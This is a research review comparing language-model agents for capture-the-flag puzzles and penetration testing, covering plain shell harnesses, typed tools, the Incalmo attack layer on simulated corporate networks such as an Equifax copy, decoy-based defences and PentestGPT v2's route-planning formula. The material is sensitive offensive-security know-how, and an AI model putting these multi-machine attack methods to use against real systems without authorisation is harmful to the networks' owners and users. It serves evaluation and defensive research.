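Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) challenged EnIGMA more directly in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They tested their own agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level puzzles of which EnIGMA had solved 72. They gave the agent a shell, Python and many installed programs, but prohibited text editors and interactive tools. It solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%.

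The two percentages may overstate the difference between the systems. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 puzzles, mostly because they depended on web resources that no longer existed. If all 72 puzzles that EnIGMA solved were among the remaining 85, it solved 85% of those. The plain agent also had five attempts at each puzzle, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote its plans.

Turtayev and colleagues' results are more convincing as evidence of what a plain harness can do. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 puzzles in ten attempts with the original InterCode harness, and 78 in five attempts with the improved harness, without help from o1-preview. The improved harness had the agent write down a thought before each action, showed it up to 3,500 characters of each output instead of 500, and allowed 30 turns instead of ten.

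The ablations suggest that the format of the model's replies mattered more than extra programs or turns. Turtayev and colleagues used a GPT-4o feature that makes the model reply in fixed fields, so that its commands and answers arrive in a valid form. The agent solved eight fewer puzzles when they instead extracted commands from free text. It solved three fewer without the extra installed programs, and four fewer when they cut the limit from 30 turns to ten. Differences of three or four puzzles could easily be chance.

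This result has two limitations. First, the models had probably seen some of the puzzles in training (contamination), because some agents submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles. Memorization alone can hardly explain the rise from 43 to 78, though, because GPT-4o had memorized the same material in both harnesses. Second, only one of the 85 puzzles was a binary exploitation task, so an agent can do very well on the set without ever needing to keep a debugger open.

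In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the agents that student teams entered in the classroom track of CSAW's 2025 contest for language models. Most teams chose light prompting with tools and retries over elaborate multi-agent systems. They may have chosen simpler designs as much for ease of building as for performance.

### STRIATUM-CTF's typed tools

The central idea of *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) is to give tools fixed fields. The system connects Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic. Each tool has a schema that describes its fields and the type of value each one accepts. A port number, for instance, must be a whole number from 1 to 65,535. If the model invents an option or puts text where a number belongs, the software rejects the call before anything runs and returns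 an error that the model can act on.

The tools include a debugger, a decompiler (which turns compiled code back into readable code), and angr, which works out what input would lead a program to a chosen point. They also include a general command tool with few checks.

A schema cannot catch a value that has the right form but is wrong. It also doesn't solve the old problem of programs that do not finish. Hugglestone and colleagues report that a tool sometimes accepted a valid call and never returned, which used up the rest of the hour allotted to the run. They recommend a time limit on every call.

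The system attempted each of 15 challenges three times at each level of written guidance. With the full 4,147 lines of guidance, it succeeded in 39 of 45 runs, or 86.7%. With 55 lines that described only the tools, it succeeded in 35, or 77.8%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71), and the system solved nine of the 15 challenges in every run at every level of guidance. An operator told it to continue about every ten minutes but gave no hints.

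In November 2025 the team also entered STRIATUM-CTF in a live four-hour contest at Florida State University. More than 30 teams registered, and 22 of them, including STRIATUM-CTF, solved at least one challenge. The system came first with 215 points, and the top two human teams scored 205 and 200. The organisers had not previously published the challenges, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. But this was a single event won by a narrow margin, and the system's results varied between identical runs.

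These results don't show whether the typed tools helped, because every run used the same tools and model, and nobody gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same challenges with a raw shell. It might have done just as well. Some challenges also suited the tools unusually closely. One came from angr's own tutorials and matched a single angr function, and the system always solved it within about three minutes. Hugglestone and colleagues did not keep logs of individual calls, so they cannot count how many the schemas rejected. They acknowledge all these limitations and present typed tools as a design principle, and they do not claim to have measured an effect.

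They also propose an experiment to measure this. Several models, including a leading proprietary model and an openly available one of similar size, would attempt the same challenges using typed tools and, separately, a raw shell. Both interfaces would give access to the same installed programs. If typed tools raised every model's results by a similar amount, the interface would explain the improvement. If they helped only some models, the interface's value would depend on the model, as Zhang and colleagues' pseudoterminal results already hint.

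A program between the model and its tools would log every call. The researchers could use these logs to calculate how often the schema rejects a call, how often calls are invalid, what share succeed, and how long the model takes to recover from an error. Measuring calls gives far more data than measuring solved challenges, but a model that makes fewer malformed calls may not solve more challenges, because a malformed command in a shell often wastes only one turn.

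If the typed debugger kept its session open while the shell could run only one command at a time, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of typed commands from the effect of a persistent session. The challenges would also have to be harder than the current 15, because the system always solves nine of those, and no interface can improve its results on them.

### Four harnesses and three models

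The closest existing experiment is by Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They tested four harnesses with each of three Anthropic models on 17 challenges newly written for a university contest. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge. The table gives the number of challenges solved.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
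|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, clearly outperformed two harnesses researchers had built for this kind of task. Tang and colleagues attribute this to long-range planning and free use of the terminal. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could run any command and install missing programs. The two specialised agents had fixed sets of tools or custom commands for simple jobs such as reading a file. A model may be better at using the standard command than the custom one.

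The two web challenges give the most specific evidence for the value of persistent sessions. The NYU agent solved neither with any model, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a network tool that could not hold an interactive session. With Sonnet 4.5, the proprietary agent solved both and Claude Code solved one. Two challenges are very few, and the harnesses differ in too many other ways to isolate the network tool's effect. But the finding fits the plain-agent results. An agent with full use of a terminal can write its own program to hold a connection open, so the lack of an interactive tool matters mainly for agents whose designers replaced the terminal with something narrower.

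The choice of harness made little difference for Haiku 3.5, which solved three challenges with each of three harnesses and one with the fourth. A better interface cannot help much when the model fails at the reasoning, at least on challenges this hard.

### Cybench with only a shell and Python

When Zhang and colleagues introduced Cybench in 2024, no model could solve, without hints, a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The best score was 17.5%, which left plenty of room for better tools to raise scores, but much less room remained two years later.

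In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on 39 of the challenges, for 117 runs per model. The agents had a shell, Python and a tool for submitting answers, but no debugger sessions or typed security tools. Each run could cost at most $2.10.

| Model, July 2026 or earlier | Success rate | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 |
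| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 |

GPT-5.5 refused seven of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in the other 110. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved the other 11. Because refusals were the only failures, interactive or typed tools could not raise either model's Cybench score. The scores at the bottom of the table mostly reflect the developers' safeguards, and a debugger would not change them.

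Tools could still help DeepSeek v4 Flash, which refused nothing and failed 16 runs, though some of those failures may be due only to the budget. With a limit of $0.80 per run, the model would have scored 76.1%, so the extra $1.30 added about ten points with no change to the interface. Claude Opus 4.8 also had more to gain from a larger budget.

These results do not rule out a benefit from interactive tools on harder work. A survey by He and colleagues concludes that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems, and when the model is strong enough, Cybench scores no longer show whether an interface is good or merely adequate. A good interface might still save effort on Cybench, where DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 21.

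## Incalmo: high-level attack actions for networks of many machines

By 2026 a shell and Python were enough for most of the Cybench puzzles, but each of those puzzles is small and self-contained. An attack on a company's network can take hundreds of steps across dozens of machines. In 2025 Singer, Lucas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested how well language models could carry out such attacks. With a shell, the models failed on almost every network. The team then built Incalmo, an abstraction layer that lets a model request high-level actions and leaves the details to ordinary programs. With Incalmo, models that had failed with a shell began to succeed.

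### The test networks

The November 2025 version of MHBench, the team's collection of simulated networks, has 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand and wrote a program to generate the other 30. For each one, the program creates two to four subnetworks, connects them at random, and picks 30% of the machines in the inner subnetworks as goals. To reach a goal, the attacker must copy out a data file or take full control of the machine.

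The program also creates a route from the attacker's machine to every goal. It gives the machines along the way either a known software flaw or an insecure setting, such as a password stored in plain text. A separate check confirms that every goal is reachable, so an agent cannot fail merely because a network has no solution.

The hand-designed networks include a chain, in which each of 25 machines holds credentials for another, and a star, in which all 25 machines share one network and each has its own flaws. Two others imitate real incidents, including the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The targets in that network are 15 machines that control physical equipment.

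The other imitates the breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, from which attackers stole an estimated 143 million personal records in 2017. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), which describes a sister system for testing defences, divides that breach into three stages. The attackers entered through a known flaw in a web server, found an unencrypted file of database credentials there, and used the credentials to copy out the data. The simulated version has two web servers in front of 48 databases, and one server holds credentials for all 48. The Incalmo team's own solution takes 246 tasks, or about five for each database.

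### Why agents with a shell failed

The team wrote a complete solution for each network and, for two of them (the Equifax copy and a chain), compared it with the commands the agents issued. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant, meaning the solution never used that program on that machine. The agents tried to guess passwords where guessing could not work, looked for misconfigurations that did not exist, and attacked services that had no flaw. In the first version of the study, which covered six models from 2024, the range was 28% to 81%.

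Calling a command "irrelevant" depends on hindsight, because anyone exploring an unfamiliar network has to try things that turn out to be useless. A written solution may also miss a route. The team checked the irrelevant commands for alternative solutions and found none. However, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that password guessing did work on another MHBench network, where Claude Opus 4.6 gained full control of machines by trying a default password. The percentages show that the agents were unfocused, but they don't exactly measure wasted effort.

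The second problem was that the agents carried out 6% to 41% of the tasks wrongly. Often they scanned a machine for known flaws with the wrong options, and the scanner reported none. This is worse than a malformed command because no error message appears, so the agent wrongly believes the machine has no known flaws and has no reason to check.

Even the agents' relevant and correct commands rarely did more than identify machines on the network. In the first version of the study, the agents issued 235 such commands across all models and trials on the two networks, and 229 of them only identified machines.

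Agents that broke into a machine had two further problems. First, they could easily lose control of the machines they captured. The inner machines of a network are often reachable only through other captured machines, so losing one connection can cut an agent off from everything beyond it. Second, long command output filled up their contexts, as it does for other penetration-testing agents.

### How Incalmo divides the work

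Incalmo replaces the model's command line with five kinds of task that the model can order: scan a network, move from one machine to another, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. The model must name the machines involved but does not choose the software or the settings. Prewritten programs carry out the task and return a short result, such as the name of a newly captured machine.

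Moving to another machine hides the most detail from the model. The model gives the same order whichever method is used, and the program looks up the information Incalmo already has about the target and which methods could work. If the target has a flaw listed in the team's library, the program can run the matching attack. If an earlier search found credentials for the target, the program can log in with those.

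Two services keep records that the model would otherwise have to hold in its context. The environment state service is a database of the machines found so far, the software running on them, and the credentials and access the agent has gained. The attack graph service uses this database to work out possible routes to a target. It searches the part of the network that is known when the model queries it, because an intruder starts out knowing almost nothing about the network and learns more with every scan. Older tools of this kind assume that the user already has a complete map.

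The model reads 147 lines of documentation, then writes its commands and queries as short Python functions. Writing code lets it combine several steps, such as running the same search on every machine it controls. If the code contains a mistake, Incalmo returns the error and the model can try again. The researchers built Incalmo on Caldera, an open-source program from the research organisation MITRE that imitates attackers. Caldera's library supported none of the five tasks, so the researchers wrote programs for all five.

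Other hacking agents also separate planning from execution, and D-CIPHER uses language models for both. According to *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), an agent that must follow a plan has fewer possible next steps to consider and is less likely to switch back and forth between approaches. In that argument, the plan stays fixed once the planner has written it. A model using Incalmo can change its plan after every result, so only the short list of possible actions narrows its choices.

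Incalmo uses a language model to plan an attack and ordinary code to carry it out. Using ordinary code for execution is the more unusual choice. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares ten systems. In eight of them a language model makes the plan, and most of those eight also use one to carry it out. CheckMate, one of the other two, nearly reverses Incalmo's arrangement. It uses a classical planner, a program that searches through explicitly described situations, to make the plan and a language model for part of the execution.

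A classical planner will find a valid sequence of actions if its problem description allows one. A language model isn't guaranteed to find that sequence, and it has to fit the whole plan into a limited context. Incalmo's attack graph service provides some of the planner's reliability, but only when the model queries it.

### One run against the Equifax copy

The team published a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that shows how few decisions Incalmo leaves to the model. The instructions described a security exercise, set the goals of taking all critical data and reaching all critical machines, and included one range of network addresses.

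The model first queried Incalmo for a list of known machines. The list contained only the machine it was attacking from, which was outside the target network. The model ordered a scan of the address range from there, and the scan found the two web servers. It then ordered a move to one of them without using the attack graph service to check whether the server was vulnerable, which it was.

Next, the model ordered a search of the captured server, which found credentials for all 48 databases. It moved to the first database, searched it, found a data file and copied it out. It then did the same for the other 47.

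The program for copying data found the path for moving a file from an inner database to the outside, so the model never had to work it out. Most of the model's other decisions followed naturally from the previous result. Continuing an attack was harder for the models than making any single decision. In many other runs, a model reached one goal and stopped, although it could have used the attack graph service to find more open routes. The team suspects that models rarely see attacks on large networks, or graphs of them, in their training data.

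### From ten networks to 40

To measure progress, the team treated each network as an attack graph, G = (S, A, S₀, S_g). S is the set of situations an attacker can reach, such as having control of a certain server, and A is the set of actions that lead from one situation to another. S₀ contains the starting points and S_g the goals. If R is the set of situations that an agent reached, the three measures of success are:

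- full success, if R contains every goal in S_g;
- partial success, if R contains at least one goal;
- coverage, the fraction |R| / |S|.

Partial success is a lenient standard, since one file from one of 48 databases is enough. Coverage gives some credit to an agent that makes progress but never reaches a goal.

The first version of the study used the ten hand-designed networks and six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. With Incalmo, at least one model fully succeeded on five networks, and at least one partially succeeded on four more. With a shell, the only success was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied one file from a chain network.

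The highest coverage on each network ranged from 48% to 100% with Incalmo and from 1% to 30% with a shell. On the Equifax copy, four models reached more than 99% of the situations with Incalmo but 0.8% with a shell, which would be about two of the 246 tasks.

These totals are best cases. The researchers counted the best of each model's five trials, because an attacker can also run a model again. They also combined the results of six models, so a network counted if one run out of 30 was good enough. Individual models were less dependable. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached at least one goal in all five trials on five of the ten networks. Only Haiku fully succeeded in all five trials on a network, and it did so only on the Colonial Pipeline copy.

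On the tenth network, which resembles that of a medium-sized company, the agent needed to scan once from outside and again from inside. The best models never ran the second scan because they pursued other targets instead. The attack graph service was little help because it had no detailed model of which machines a firewall allows to communicate, so it could not indicate that a scan from a new position would reveal something new.

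In the November 2025 version, the team tested Incalmo and the best shell agent with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, giving each five trials on each of 40 networks. Incalmo acquired critical data or machines on 37 networks, and the shell agent did so on three. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost less than $15 in model fees. As Incalmo's planner, Sonnet 4 read an average of about 269,000 tokens per attack, and the longest attack took 1.5 million.

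The 37 successes are best compared with the nine full or partial successes in the first version, rather than the five full ones. The rates are almost the same, 92.5% and 90%, but the later result is much stronger because it comes from one model with five trials per network, instead of six models with 30 trials per network, and because a program generated three-quarters of the networks. The gap between 37 and three is far too large to be chance, and a difference between models cannot explain it because both systems ran Sonnet 4.

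### Removing parts of Incalmo

Incalmo gives the model high-level actions, working attacks and a set of records. To separate their effects, the team removed parts of the system and retested the six older models on the ten networks.

The researchers first removed the five high-level tasks but kept the two services. The models then had to build their attacks from 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. None of the six models reached a goal on any network.

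The 19 actions mirror the building blocks that Incalmo's own programs use. The models still had working attacks for known flaws, without having to get any command syntax right, and they still had the records of the network. Ready-made attacks therefore cannot fully explain Incalmo's success. The programs that combine small actions into a complete task also seem to matter a great deal.

The test was harder than it needed to be. The researchers allowed only the 19 preset actions so that the services could keep track of what had happened, and a model could not open a shell for anything else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on one chain network when it had an ordinary shell instead. Adding a shell to the 19 actions and the services would have made a fairer comparison, and a model might then have scored above zero.

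Removing the services had a smaller effect. The models kept the five tasks but could no longer query the state of the network or possible routes, although the programs carrying out the tasks still used that information. Each model then succeeded, fully or partially, on one to five fewer networks. GPT-4o mini had one of the largest drops, with partial success on only two networks.

Small models with Incalmo fully succeeded on five of the ten networks and at least partially on nine. The only success by large models with just a shell was a single file that Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied from the chain network. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku copied all 25 files from that network with Incalmo. Model size does matter when models have only a shell, and Anthropic points out that Sonnet did better than Haiku there.

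Naptime's tools, by contrast, did little for the weakest model, because using them took skill. Incalmo removes most of the need for that skill. Even so, one of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did not always reach higher coverage with Incalmo than with a shell.

For the November 2025 version, the team also tested a system that kept planning separate from execution but replaced all the fixed programs with language models. It succeeded on none of the three networks they tried. The sample is small, but the result suggests that separating the two is not enough if the part that executes the plan makes mistakes.

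D-CIPHER did benefit from a similar division of work between language models, but a CTF usually involves one target, and an executor that fails can try again. In a large network, every later step may depend on the executor capturing a machine and keeping control of it.

### The model's contribution and the toolkit's

The team wrote a small library that matches known flaws with ways to exploit them, so the model did not have to discover a flaw or develop an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools before it could threaten real networks.

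The 30 generated networks show that Incalmo works on new layouts, which tests planning and the programs' flexibility. They are weaker evidence that it would work on a network with unfamiliar software, where the library might contain no suitable attack. A model with a shell could at least try to write one, but Incalmo's five tasks give a model no obvious way to do so.

The sister project, Perry, provides a more direct test because it includes attackers with high-level actions and no language model. Its action layer and network records are much like Incalmo's, and the toolkit is even called Perry in the instructions that models received in the first Incalmo study. Singer and colleagues wrote the attackers as fixed scripts. One script explores the network depth-first, following each route to its end before trying another. A second imitates DarkSide, a ransomware group. Both attacked the same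 kind of Equifax copy, with 48 databases.

| Who makes the plan | Available actions | Result on the Equifax copy |
|---|---|---|
| Six models from 2024 | Shell commands | No data |
| The same six models | 19 small actions | No data |
| The same six models | Incalmo's five tasks | Some data for all six, all data for four |
| Depth-first script | Perry's high-level actions | All data |
| DarkSide script | Perry's high-level actions | All data |

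The scripts' results are averages over three trials, so the scripts reached every goal in every trial. The language models' results are the best of five trials. On this network, a script without a language model was at least as good as the models and more reliable. It did not stop after one database, as the models often did.

This greatly weakens the Equifax result as evidence of hacking skill. Once the toolkit could break into machines and copy out data, the remaining plan was simple enough to write down in advance. The models did show that they could learn an unfamiliar toolkit from a short description and find a sensible order of steps on their own. The outcome also still depended partly on the model, since four took all the data and two did not.

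A script needs a human author who understands how such attacks usually proceed, but the Perry scripts ran unchanged on five different networks. The depth-first script reached all its goals on four of them and 66% on the fifth, a tree-shaped company network. The DarkSide script also reached 66% there, and only 33% on the star network. A language model may adapt better when a network does not fit the expected pattern, so the networks where the scripts fall short would be the best places to look for an advantage. Running the scripts on all 40 MHBench networks would show how many of Incalmo's 37 successes needed a language model.

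The shell results are a fairer measure of what the models could do alone, but they apply only to models of that period. Claude Opus 4.6 has since done much better without Incalmo. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave it standard penetration-testing tools and one hour on each of eight MHBench scenarios, the largest with 30 machines. The model captured 67 of the 164 flags, including every flag in the four small and medium-sized scenarios.

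### Attacks on defended networks

Nobody defended the networks in the Incalmo experiments. An agent could run noisy scans and try attack after attack without anyone blocking it or taking back a captured machine. High-level actions may even be a disadvantage against a defender if the programs behind them always work in the same recognisable way. Incalmo is designed so that others can add stealthier tasks, but the main experiments did not require stealth.

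A defender can greatly change how well a scripted attacker does. In the Perry experiments, Singer and colleagues added ten decoy machines and 50 decoy credentials to the Equifax copy, and the depth-first script still reached 86% of its goals on average. When they also monitored every machine closely enough to detect contact with a decoy, the script reached only 3%. The decoys did little by themselves, but they gave the defence a reliable sign of an intruder.

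Decoys may work better against language models. An attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them. This difference could be luck, because the attacker rarely succeeded even without decoys. Stronger evidence is that it directed about 90% of its commands at the decoys when they were present. A service like Incalmo's that lists every known machine and route would not necessarily help the attacker, because it might list the decoys too.

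Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used language models to defend two of their scenarios against Opus 4.6. In the smaller one, with six machines, Opus took all six flags when there was no defence and four when one agent defended a single important machine. In the larger one, with 30 machines, it took 20 flags without a defence and between 18 and 21 with one machine defended. When the defenders covered every machine, Opus took no flags in either scenario.

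In the larger scenario, the defenders achieved part of that success by making every server unreachable. They set the firewalls on all the machines to refuse traffic by default before the attacker could gain a lasting foothold. In a real company, this would stop an intruder, but it would also stop the company from using its own servers. A fair test would have to check that the network still worked for its ordinary users.

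An interface can restrict what a defender can do. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built defending agents on top of Perry that can act only by filling in a typed report and choosing an action from an approved list. The agents contained a scripted attack modelled on DarkSide in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the five failures, the software rejected the agent's report because it did not match the required format, and in the fifth the agent chose to take no action. However, the same checks also prevent agents from taking unapproved actions.

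## Five penetration-testing systems compared across four models

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo mainly with a shell. Systems from different teams are harder to compare because each team usually chooses its own models and targets. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran five open-source systems with the same four models on the same three benchmarks. They concluded that the differences between harnesses shrink as models improve, and that most of the remaining failures come from poor planning, which neither better tools nor better models will fix.

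The oldest of the five systems is PentestGPT, which Deng and others published in 2024. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One session with the model keeps the overall plan as a task tree, a written outline of what the system has tried, what it has found and what it should try next. A second session turns the chosen task into commands for the human operator, and a third shortens the output.

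AutoPT is a single agent that moves through fixed phases. PentestAgent and VulnBot divide the work among several agents. Cochise specialises in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing an organisation's accounts and computers.

The first benchmark has 104 web-hacking challenges from the security company XBOW, and each challenge typically takes one to three steps. The second has 13 machines from the practice sites Hack The Box and VulnHub, and the agent must gain full control of each. The third, GOAD, is a practice Active Directory network with five hosts, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps. The table shows the best of three trials for two of the four models.

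| System | Web challenges, GPT-4o | Web challenges, GPT-5 | Machines (of 13), GPT-4o | Machines (of 13), GPT-5 | GOAD hosts (of 5), GPT-4o | GOAD hosts (of 5), GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

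### Did the systems converge?

Deng and colleagues report that the gaps between systems shrank "by over half" when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They measured the gap on the web challenges as a share of the lowest score. With GPT-4o, the gap was 12 points, or 44% of the lowest score of 27. With GPT-5, it was 9 points, or 22.5% of the lowest score of 40. The share fell by slightly less than half, and the gap in points fell by a quarter.

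A relative gap also shrinks when all the scores rise by the same amount. If every system had gained 13 points, the relative gap would have fallen from 44% to 30%, even though the difference in points would not have changed.

Deng and colleagues report that the gap on the 13 machines fell from two machines to one. This is true only without Cochise, which captured four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. Cochise was designed for a different kind of target, which could justify leaving it out, but they do not mention doing so.

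The trend did not continue with later models either. Deng and colleagues then tested the other four systems with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. In all six settings, the best and worst systems were 8 to 11 points apart on the web challenges.

The result also depends on which systems one compares. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 specialised systems on 22 of XBOW's challenges, all with the model DeepSeek v3.2. Scores ranged from 18 to 88 out of a possible 130 points. A version of PentestGPT that others had modified to run without a human operator came last, and VulnBot came second to last with 27. Two general coding agents with short prompts, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69, both ahead of nine of the 13 specialised systems.

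Peng and colleagues then tried other models in two of the better systems. The gap between them narrowed from 11 points to 7 with Claude Opus 4.6 but widened to 19 with GPT-5.2. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system that had been behind scored higher.

So harnesses still matter a lot. The similar scores in the first comparison probably mean that those particular designs add little to a good model. Deng and colleagues say, plausibly, that this is because the designers were working around weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT summarises output, for example, because the models of its time could read much less text at once.

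### Tool failures and planning failures

To find out why the systems failed, Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each system. Two researchers labelled the runs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

In what the paper calls a Type A failure, the agent has the right idea but cannot carry it out. For example, it may recognise a database flaw but lack the program to exploit it, or it may write the command incorrectly. In a Type B failure, the agent has already shown that it can use its tools, but it chooses its steps badly or loses information it needs. Simpler names for the two are "tool failures" and "planning failures".

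Tool failures made up 42% of the total. Missing tools and wrong syntax accounted for 26%, and misread output and gaps in knowledge for 16%. The planning failures, 58% of the total, came in four forms:

- forgetting something found earlier, such as a password (18%);
- committing to one route too early (16%);
- exploring without ever attacking, or otherwise balancing the two badly (12%);
- completing separate steps without joining them into an attack (12%).

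The mix of failures changed with task length. On the short web challenges, 68% of failures were tool failures, while on GOAD 79% were planning failures. Planning failures dominated once a task needed more than five steps. However, the benchmarks differ in more than length, since one is a set of websites and the other is a Windows network.

Deng and colleagues checked the tool-failure category by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it had lacked. Its score on the 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%, a gain of 11 or 12 challenges. PentestGPT had previously failed 76. If 68% of those failures were tool failures, there were about 52 tool failures, and the added documentation and instructions fixed fewer than a quarter of them.

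A complete fix was unlikely because documentation cannot replace a missing program, and an agent that gets past a bad command may then fail for another reason. The check shows that better tooling can fix some failures, but it does little to test the 68% figure.

A run can also be hard to label, because one kind of failure can lead to the other. *PentestAgent* (2024), which introduced one of the five systems, describes an agent that writes a faulty command, wrongly blames the exploit and starts debugging it, so a tool failure leads to a planning failure. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) notes that an early mistake can also hide abilities needed later, since an agent that never finds the vulnerable page cannot show whether it could have exploited it.

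### How PentestGPT v2 works

Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT v2 to address both kinds of failure. It is a single agent that runs its own commands.

To address tool failures, the harness has 38 security tools with fixed fields, much like STRIATUM-CTF's. It also combines tools into larger routines that try an alternative when one tool fails, and it can look up general documentation on tools and attacks.

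For planning failures, the harness estimates how difficult each possible attack route is:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the current routes. In a pilot study, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the routes fairly well, so the harness uses only their relative size. E is the average strength of the evidence along the route, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for a working login. C is the share of the model's context already in use, and S is the success rate on that route so far.

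The agent gathers more information when a route's difficulty is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. The harness drops a route if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but a newly discovered password can bring it back.

The formula combines the difficulty of a route with how full the context is, which has little to do with the target. Even a guess counts as 0.3 for evidence, so the three terms other than context fullness can add up to at most 0.71. As a result, the harness cannot drop a route until the context is more than 45% full, however hopeless the route looks.

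To choose which route to work on next, the harness looks for the highest value of

P + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × difficulty

P is an estimate of how likely the route is to succeed, which the harness updates after each action. N is the number of actions so far, and n is the number spent on this route, so the middle term favours routes that have been tried less. P and the middle term together are a standard method for searching a tree of options, to which Deng and colleagues added the penalty for difficulty.

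Finally, the harness keeps its findings in a database outside the model's context, as Incalmo's state service does. At each step, the harness gives the model only the facts relevant to the current route and short summaries of the other routes.

A Hack The Box machine called Falafel shows the intended effect. PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords from the site's database, tried 47 times to crack them and got no further. After repeated failures, v2 raised its difficulty estimate for that route and looked for other ways past the login. It then retrieved documentation about a quirk of PHP, the site's programming language, that let it in without the password. It needed both the change of course and the document, and the document came from the part of v2 meant to address tool failures.

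### Scores and ablations

With Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the web challenges in its best trial and 89% on average. The best older system with the same model solved 60%. PentestGPT v2 also captured 12 of the 13 machines and four of the five GOAD hosts, while the best older systems captured nine machines and two hosts.

In the ablation study, Deng and colleagues started with a raw shell and a simple prompt, then added the parts of v2 one at a time. They used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The last row gives the four older systems' results with the same model.

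| Configuration | Web challenges | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty estimates and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Four older systems | 50–61% | 7–9 | 1–2 |

The raw shell did about as well as the older systems, which suggests that the older systems' designs no longer helped much. This is better evidence for that conclusion than the convergence figures, and it agrees with Peng and colleagues' results for plain coding agents.

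On GOAD, the tools added no hosts, while search and memory added one each. We would expect this if most failures there come from planning, but the evidence is only two hosts on a single network.

The web results fit the theory less well. If most failures on short tasks are tool failures, the tools should have produced most of the improvement, but they added 14 points, while search and memory together added 17. This may be because GPT-5.2 makes fewer tool errors than the models in the 200 labelled runs. The eight points from memory alone are still surprising, because v2 needed a median of only 12 model calls per web challenge and so had little opportunity to lose information. Memory may also help by selecting the relevant facts, even when none have been lost.

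Deng and colleagues added the parts in one fixed order, so the gain credited to each part might change if the order did. They also added the difficulty estimates and the search together, though a smaller test partly separates their effects. On 30 practice runs with GPT-4o, v2 completed 68.4% of subtasks without the difficulty penalty in the search formula and 73.8% with it. Deng and colleagues used the same runs to tune the formula, so the gain of 5.4 percentage points is probably somewhat too high.

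### PentestGPT v2 on new machines

All 13 machines in the benchmark have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training. Deng and colleagues therefore also entered v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a 2025 Hack The Box competition with newly released machines. It captured 10 of the competition's 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It captured all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the hardest class.

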